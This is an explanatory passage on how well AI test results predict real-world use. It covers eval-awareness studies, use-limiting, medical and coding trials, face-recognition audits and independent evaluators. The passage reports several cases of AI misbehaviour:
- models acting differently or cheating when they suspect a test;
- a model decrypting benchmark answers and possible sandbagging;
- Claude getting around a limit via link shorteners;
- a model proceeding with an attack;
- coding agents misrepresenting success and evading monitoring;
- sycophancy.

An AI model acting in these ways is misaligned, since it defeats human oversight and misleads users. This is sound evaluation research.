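This worry goes away if a and b in the formula are equal, because recognition then makes no difference to the result, however common it is. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. cheema complains that the wording and incomplete results of the Mythos 5.2 system card make it unclear how often the model was aware of a test. cheema also complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is the gap between a and b.

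Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, provide some evidence for the reply. At OpenAI, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

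A small experiment suggests the opposite for one of the newest models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did the experiment in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may be compatible with the OpenAI results, because the added line hinted at what the test measured. If so, a model that only suspects it is being tested is less of a problem than one that can guess what the tester wants.

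Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness has also already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn's talk describes experiments in which removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it had the opposite effect. A safety test would therefore be too reassuring if the model recognised it as a test.

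A model that recognizes a test can also raise its score directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, and its low score would then be poor evidence that it lacked them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with over 100 expert contributors, that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

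A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. In the incidents involving the misconfigured internet connection, Claude had been told that everything was simulated. Anthropic later edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead with the attack. Training a model on many artificial exercises might encourage this mistake, although these cases don't establish the cause.

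One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model respond to them. The conversations look real because people actually had them, and they sample a definite population. But they can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists.

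Another remedy is to study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. This approach avoids most of the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, but it reveals failures only after users have encountered them.

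### Test each use, or limit what the system can do

A buyer who can't test a system for every task can test it for each intended use. A company that wanted Astra to check contracts, answer customers and write code could treat these as three decisions, each with its own test cases and its own limit on errors. The tester would again have a population of cases to sample from, and nobody would have to trust the system in general.

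The amount of testing grows with the number of uses. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% for each of 40 uses would take about 12,000 cases without a failure, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new version. Demand ratings like Zhou and colleagues' could help a company decide which uses to test first. But employees will try the system on uses beyond those 40, and an agent working on a permitted task may take steps that nobody listed.

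The alternative is to limit what the system can do, whatever it tries. If the hospital wants a general agent to book appointments, it could give the agent access to the calendar but not to email, the web or patient records, and require a person to approve cancellations. The worst result would then be a muddled calendar and some missed appointments. The hospital would still need evidence that the limits work, but they are ordinary software, which is easier to test than a neural network and can sometimes be proved correct. The limits would also hold even if the agent could tell when it was being tested.

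Limits can fail, though. Claude got around one by using link-shortening services, and a configuration error removed another. Testers should therefore check the limits with a capable agent that is trying to get past them, in a setting where success does no harm. Limits also don't prevent harm from actions the system is allowed to take. The false tip went through an ordinary web form, and a model can report a wrong finding on an X-ray while doing the task the hospital bought it for.

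So the hospital should put most of its effort into testing the X-ray model, which has one well-defined use and can do harm simply by being wrong. For an agent with open-ended work, strict limits should come first, because no test can cover everything the agent will meet. Limits also reduce the number of uses that need testing. But they make the agent less useful, since one that needs approval for every step saves little time. Good results on 40 uses would be weak evidence about anything else the agent could do without the limits, though a company will be tempted to remove them after seeing such results.

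## How well have test results predicted performance in use?

Even when a company tests a system for exactly the use it has in mind, the result is a prediction and can turn out wrong. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as explaining that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. The post calls this the evaluation gap. The finding has unusually broad backing, since 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the report. But a buyer can't tell from "often" how large the gap is or when to expect one. Finding out requires cases in which somebody measured both the test score and what happened to the people who used the system.

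### Medical advice at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured both test results and performance in use. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the symptoms might indicate.

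The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

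| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 48% at most | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them did worse than the control group, who had no chatbot. The researchers report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If chatbot users succeeded in at most 34.5% of cases, those odds imply that the control group succeeded in at most 48%.

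The exchange broke down in two places, and the first was in what people told the chatbot. In real conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, people left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those people added more later. Two people given the headache scenario, which describes bleeding around the brain, both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers cite this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A good doctor would have asked the first person how quickly the headache started.

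The second breakdown was that people struggled to pick out the right suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. A model given the question directly may well list more conditions than a person does. This affects the comparison with the control group less, since everyone in the trial answered as a layperson.

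Two tests without real users would have missed the problem. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to identify. This is a reason to be cautious about other tests with simulated users, including τ-bench's airline customers.

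The trial is a limited guide to today's chatbots. The participants acted out a scenario and had no symptoms of their own. The data date from August to October 2024, so all three models are old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked more questions could plausibly fix much of the first breakdown, but people would still have to choose well among its suggestions.

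Professionals can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. The model from the hospital's vendor could therefore be excellent, and tested on exactly the right images, and still not improve the radiologists' readings.

### Programmers with and without AI

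Coding models already scored highly on benchmarks in early 2025, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, tested whether they saved programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The benchmark scores had not predicted this slowdown, and neither had the developers, who expected AI to make them faster.

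The result didn't hold in a second experiment (METR, 2026), which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones and covered more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

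An experiment can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is five hours in 70, or 7%.

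Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in the amount of documentation or the number of tests, so the times weren't always comparable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the new data suggests recent models speed developers up materially. That conclusion is probably right, but it relies heavily on interviews and on reasoning about the missing tasks. In its fuller account, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

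A careful trial, like a benchmark score, can therefore go out of date within a year. The second experiment also shows that as a tool becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. The hospital should therefore compare readings with and without the model's drafts before its radiologists depend on them.

### Twenty-eight cases of failure

One trial in medicine and two in software are too few to show how common such gaps are. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases in which, they argue, a system did well on a standard measure but failed in the way that mattered. Nine are from education, nine from healthcare, six from software engineering and four from law.

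One recurring reason test results fail to predict performance in use is proxy displacement, in which developers measure something convenient in place of what they care about. For example, one widely used type of algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because cost was a poor measure of need. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

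Temporal collapse means treating immediate success as lasting ability. For example, a student may finish an assignment with a chatbot's help but be unable to do a similar one alone a month later. Distributional concealment means that a good average hides failures for particular groups or places. Some models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to recognise features such as the source hospital or the patient's position, and they failed on images from elsewhere.

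Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of a system:

utility = capability with the system − capability without it

Lasting effects can be measured by comparing a person's ability before using the system with their unaided ability some time afterwards. In the medical trial, the chatbots' immediate utility for naming a relevant condition was about −13 percentage points. A benchmark score could not have shown this, because benchmarks don't include a comparison group of people working without the system.

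The 28 cases are useful illustrations, but they can't show that the gap is systematic. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't say how they found or chose the cases, and because every case is a supposed failure, the collection can't show how often good scores go with good results. They also give the count as 28 in most places but 25 and 24 in others.

Many of the cases also provide little evidence about how modern AI performs in use. The paper is about generative AI, but COMPAS and the healthcare cost algorithm aren't generative. One case is a 2014 study of false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. Another is an inference from older memory research that AI summaries could harm learning, with no measurements of people who used them. The paper is also inconsistent about a well-known hospital model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The main text states that the model missed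 67% of sepsis cases, but the table of cases describes its performance in an outside test as high or reasonable.

### Voters and the version tested

Test scores and performance in use sometimes differ because they come from different versions of a system. In October 2026 a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, published results from a test of seven chatbots and AI search features on questions about the midterm elections. The testers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were closer to real ones than most benchmark questions are, but people may word their questions differently when they talk to a chatbot.

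Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in the October sample were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Testers got a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of their voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

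McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of the work through an API, an interface that lets other software query a model directly. Voters mostly use the app or website, where the company can add its own instructions and safeguards. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

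If so, missing safeguards probably don't explain most of Claude's errors. But the objection is reasonable in principle, and answering it requires a comparison like the nonprofit's. The hospital could make one by running a few hundred archived referrals through both the version its vendor tested and the finished product, and counting how many findings differ.

The products were also changing. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its responses to people seeking voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers election questions. The nonprofit announced its October results eight days before the election, so voters had little time to learn whether the results still applied.

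NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots advised three invented New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, in which the user often said they were in a hurry, four listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the test didn't represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September.

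How people use a chatbot can change quickly, though. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting during one week before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the Election Day share at more than 5%. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The 0.01% figure was probably too low for the final days, when a bad recommendation could do the most harm.

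### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is the most encouraging case. AI weather models have existed only since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. A hurricane researcher quoted in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) said that by the end of that year's hurricane season, the model was already one of the best at predicting a storm's path and strength.

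The good results seem to have continued in 2026. In October, Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who used to advise the centre, told Meszaros that the model was easily the best-performing one yet. The centre ranks it among its best tools, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the AFP news agency. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which could give a town an extra day to prepare.

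The first Atlantic hurricane of the 2026 season, Isaias, formed that month. Conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and the hurricane came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 storm. One storm is weak evidence, even with many forecasts, because those forecasts are far from independent. But the result fits the model's strong record from the year before.

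Hurricane forecasts avoid several problems that spoil other tests. Forecasting models are tested on the same task they are used for, predicting where a storm will be in a few days. The answers can't leak into the training data because they don't exist yet. Within days, anyone can compare the forecast with the storm, and a wrong forecast is as easy to spot as a right one.

The comparison is also favourable because it measures only the forecast's accuracy. A better forecast saves lives only if officials issue good warnings and people act on them. The chatbots in the medical trial would also have looked excellent if the researchers had assessed only the models' own answers. The centre's forecasters are at least experts who compare several models every day, while the people in the trial had to describe their symptoms and judge the chatbots' suggestions without training.

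### What the hospital can copy

The hospital can make its test tasks as representative as the forecasters' by sampling its own referrals. It can also include the radiologists in the test, which would reveal the kind of breakdown that exam questions missed in the medical trial. Both steps take time and money, but neither requires new science.

The hospital has less control over change, but test results can be useful even when conditions change somewhat. Forecasters can adopt a new model because they can soon see how well it performs over a season of storms. The voting test's results were harder to rely on, since companies could alter their chatbots faster than anyone could repeat the test and publish the results. The hospital could ask the vendor to hold each update until hospital staff have rerun their own tests.

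Fast feedback is the advantage of weather forecasting that is hardest to copy. A forecast doesn't change a storm's path, and everyone soon sees where the storm went. A hospital that uses a model to flag images showing a collapsed lung learns quickly about false alarms, because a radiologist looks at every flagged image straight away. But if both the model and the radiologist miss a collapsed lung, the hospital may find out only if the patient comes back.

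A second radiologist could reread a random sample of the images that the model didn't flag. If one patient in 200 has a collapsed lung and the model misses a fifth of these, only about one unflagged image in 950 would show a missed case, so rereading 2,000 would turn up about two. That sample is large enough to reveal a disastrous miss rate, but far too small to tell whether an update has raised the rate from 20% to 25%. The hospital would still need a test set with hundreds of known collapsed lungs to detect that change.

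## How do evaluation findings improve models, and when does that weaken the test?

Suppose the hospital assembles 300 X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung, and the vendor's model misses 30 of them. The 10% miss rate is the main result for the hospital, but the vendor can learn more from the 30 missed images because they may show what needs fixing.

### From a failure to a repair

The vendor first looks for causes. Perhaps 14 of the missed images came from the portable machine, eight show a very small collapse, five reached the model upside down, and three were wrongly labeled and show no collapse. The vendor can rotate the upside-down images in the software that loads them, without changing the model, and correct the three labels in the answer key. It might give the model sharper images to make small collapses easier to see, and add portable images to the training data.

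These causes are guesses until somebody checks them. If half of the 300 images came from the portable machine, chance alone would put about 15 of the 30 misses on its images. The actual count of 14 would then be unremarkable, and extra portable images might not help.

After the repair, the vendor retests the model on images that were not used in the repair. Retesting only the 30 missed images would be misleading, because an unchanged model can seem to improve on them. If its output varies between runs and it detects the collapse in each of those images half the time, a second run will catch about 15 of them.

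The vendor also has to rerun its other tests, since a repair can damage something else. Training that penalizes misses more heavily usually produces more false alarms. The miss rate can also fall even though the model fails on new cases. A repaired model might find 17 of the old misses but overlook eight images it used to catch. That is nine fewer misses overall, but all eight new misses might be in patients over 80. Progress on one property also doesn't guarantee progress on others, as Rabanser and colleagues found when agents' accuracy rose faster than their reliability.

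### The face-analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that labelled faces as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a product could score well on them even if it handled darker skin poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

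In spring 2017, Microsoft's product was wrong about 6.3% of the faces. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but was wrong about 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could have explained the gap, so the researchers looked separately at the South African photographs, which had the most consistent lighting and poses. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

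In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
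| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the audit, and these were both fairer and more accurate. Microsoft had expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting more varied photographs and improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*.

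Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals at once put pressure on each of them. That is plausible, and Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did worst in the second. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have been improving.

The 2018 figures may make the named companies' products look more accurate than they were, because the second audit used the same photographs as the first. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but the paper explained how to collect them, and IBM had already built its own version of the test. On that version, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% the auditors found. Much of the difference probably comes from scoring, since IBM counted only outputs with confidence above 99%.

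The repairs were also narrow, since telling men from women is a different task from recognising a particular person. In 2019, NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. When algorithms compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. Price (2019) notes in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that searches of a police photograph database produced more false matches for African American women, which could lead to false accusations. But some algorithms avoided this disparity, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

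### A finding without a repair

A test improves a system only if somebody acts on the result. UK police use Cognitec software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) appeared in December 2025. At one of its lower settings, the software's false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

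The Home Office received the first findings about the bias in March 2024, according to Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year and a half later, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The software dated from 2020, and Cognitec had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

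Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a biased facial recognition system after complaining that a corrected, more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. They were judging the software by how many leads it produced, and false matches raise that number.

The Home Office says it has now bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. That result is more reassuring if the test was large, because a small test can miss even a large difference.

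### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well on the company's question sets, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed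 the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests also use thumbs-up ratings as a measure of success. Because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, the training and the test shared a weakness, and the good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

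OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update. But the next unwanted trait may be one that nobody has thought to measure, so giving more weight to hands-on testing could prove more useful.

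### How scoring rules encourage guessing

A test can also push models in the wrong direction through its scoring rule, even if every question is sound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models go on inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model is 25% confident in an answer. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and silence earns none. If a wrong answer costs one point, the average for a guess becomes

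0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

and the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but such an answer could still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair one with invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

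Kalai and colleagues argue that a few separate hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to guess as long as the best-known benchmarks reward it. They propose adding a rule to the questions in those benchmarks, such as "answer only if you are more than 90% confident", and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. Stating the rule is fairer to the models, because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. But the rule works only if models can follow it. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

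They prove that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but they don't measure how much benchmark scores influence the way companies train their models. Hallucination also has other causes. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays when asked. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that the people who rate answers during later training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound sure. Better benchmark scoring wouldn't fix that unless companies also changed what they reward in training. Still, leading models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience differ widely, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how much their models guess.

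Users can't easily spot the guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't, so confident wording is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

### When the test becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. This happens with tests because a score depends partly on the ability being measured and partly on peculiarities of the test. Suppose the hospital's model reads 800 of 1,000 test X-rays correctly, and the vendor trains it on the 200 failures. It then gets 100 of those right, 40 because it has become better at reading such images and 60 because it has memorised those particular ones. Its test score rises from 80% to 90%, but its accuracy on new X-rays of the same kind rises only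 to about 84%, because memorising doesn't help with images it hasn't seen.

The gap can be much wider. Brown and colleagues' video model improved with practice questions, but most of the improvement appeared even without the video, so most of the gain had little to do with using visual information.

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Models' scores dropped by 11% to 14% on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the new photographs may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that developers had tuned the models to the old ones. Heavy tuning would probably have helped some models more than others and changed their ranking, which stayed the same. The case for memorisation is stronger for GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems were probably in the models' training data. Researchers can test whether difficulty explains a drop by giving the old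 and new questions to the same people.

A more recent change of questions made little difference. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell from 50% to 48%. Removing the easiest questions could by itself explain that drop. But only some of the questions changed, and memorisation is still a problem on other benchmarks, as SWE-bench Verified showed the same year.

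### Keeping a test useful

The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the rest private. If a later model did much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, they would have reason to suspect that it had trained on the public ones. The comparison can't detect training on close imitations, which would raise both scores. Secrecy also doesn't help much when the private questions follow the same patterns as the public ones, as they did on ReXVQA. Repeated testing weakens the protection too, because a developer who tests many versions on the private questions and keeps the best is fitting the model to those questions, even without seeing them.

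Variants of each question make memorised answers less useful, but they take a lot of checking. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions that people found easy, but discarded 115 because they contained ambiguous questions, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task. If a program generated thousands of variants, they would need similar checks.

Replacing the questions regularly deals with memorisation more thoroughly, but makes it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. Testers can reduce this problem by running several older models on both the old and new questions. If those models all score about five points lower on the new questions, a new model's score probably needs a similar upward adjustment before testers compare it with last year's scores.

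Independent retests prevent the company from choosing the questions or deciding which results to publish. Some are now routine, at least for face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* brings together the agency's tests of how error rates vary by age, sex and race. But outside testers can be slow. More than a year passed between the two measurements of Microsoft's, IBM's and Megvii's products, and until the second, customers had no independent result for the new versions.

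The hospital could combine these methods on a small scale by giving the vendor half of its 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs to help with repairs and keeping the other half for a final test. After the test, it could report the miss rate for each machine and age group without sharing the images. If the vendor needed to see the missed images to make further repairs, the hospital would have to collect about 30,000 more X-rays to replace the whole test set before trusting another score.

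## Who should do the testing, and how should results decide a release?

The hospital takes on work it could have left to the vendor when it keeps half of its X-rays for a final test. The vendor's engineers know which images the model learned from, and they can test unreleased versions and trace a failure to its cause. But the vendor may lose a sale if the result is bad, and this can affect the result without any dishonesty, because a team tends to look for mistakes in a test after a poor score but not after a good one. IBM's scoring of its own face-analysis test, for example, was more favorable than the auditors' scoring.

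Outside testers don't lose a sale if a model does badly, but they often see only the finished product. The table shows the usual position of four kinds of tester, though individual cases vary considerably.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including unreleased versions | None | The developer chooses |
| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, since the developer can hire someone else next time | Often only a summary |
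| A government institute | Can be deep, by agreement or by law | No sale to lose, but open to political pressure | The government chooses |
| Academic researchers | Usually only the public product | Strong, unless the developer funds them | Usually full, but slow |

Government and academic results can both come late, as they did with the Home Office's face recognition tests and the trial of medical chatbots.

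A hospital is well placed to test an imaging model it is considering buying, because it has the right images and gains nothing from a flattering score. A small clinic couldn't afford such a test, but several clinics could share one. With an unreleased general-purpose model, nobody outside the company is as well placed to do the testing.

### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, to combine a developer's access with an outsider's independence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for this in September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that, in the company's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

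EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave equipment and space in its offices to six employees of METR, the organisation that timed programmers with and without AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions about it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

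Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Similar ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

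The charge about independence is harder to settle, because METR has published criticism of Anthropic. METR (2026) judged in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed very little because of its size and the way the company had framed the questions.

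An evaluator's terms of publication matter as much as its access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's reporting. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. This offers only limited reassurance, because readers might never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

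OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

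### METR's assessment of Anthropic

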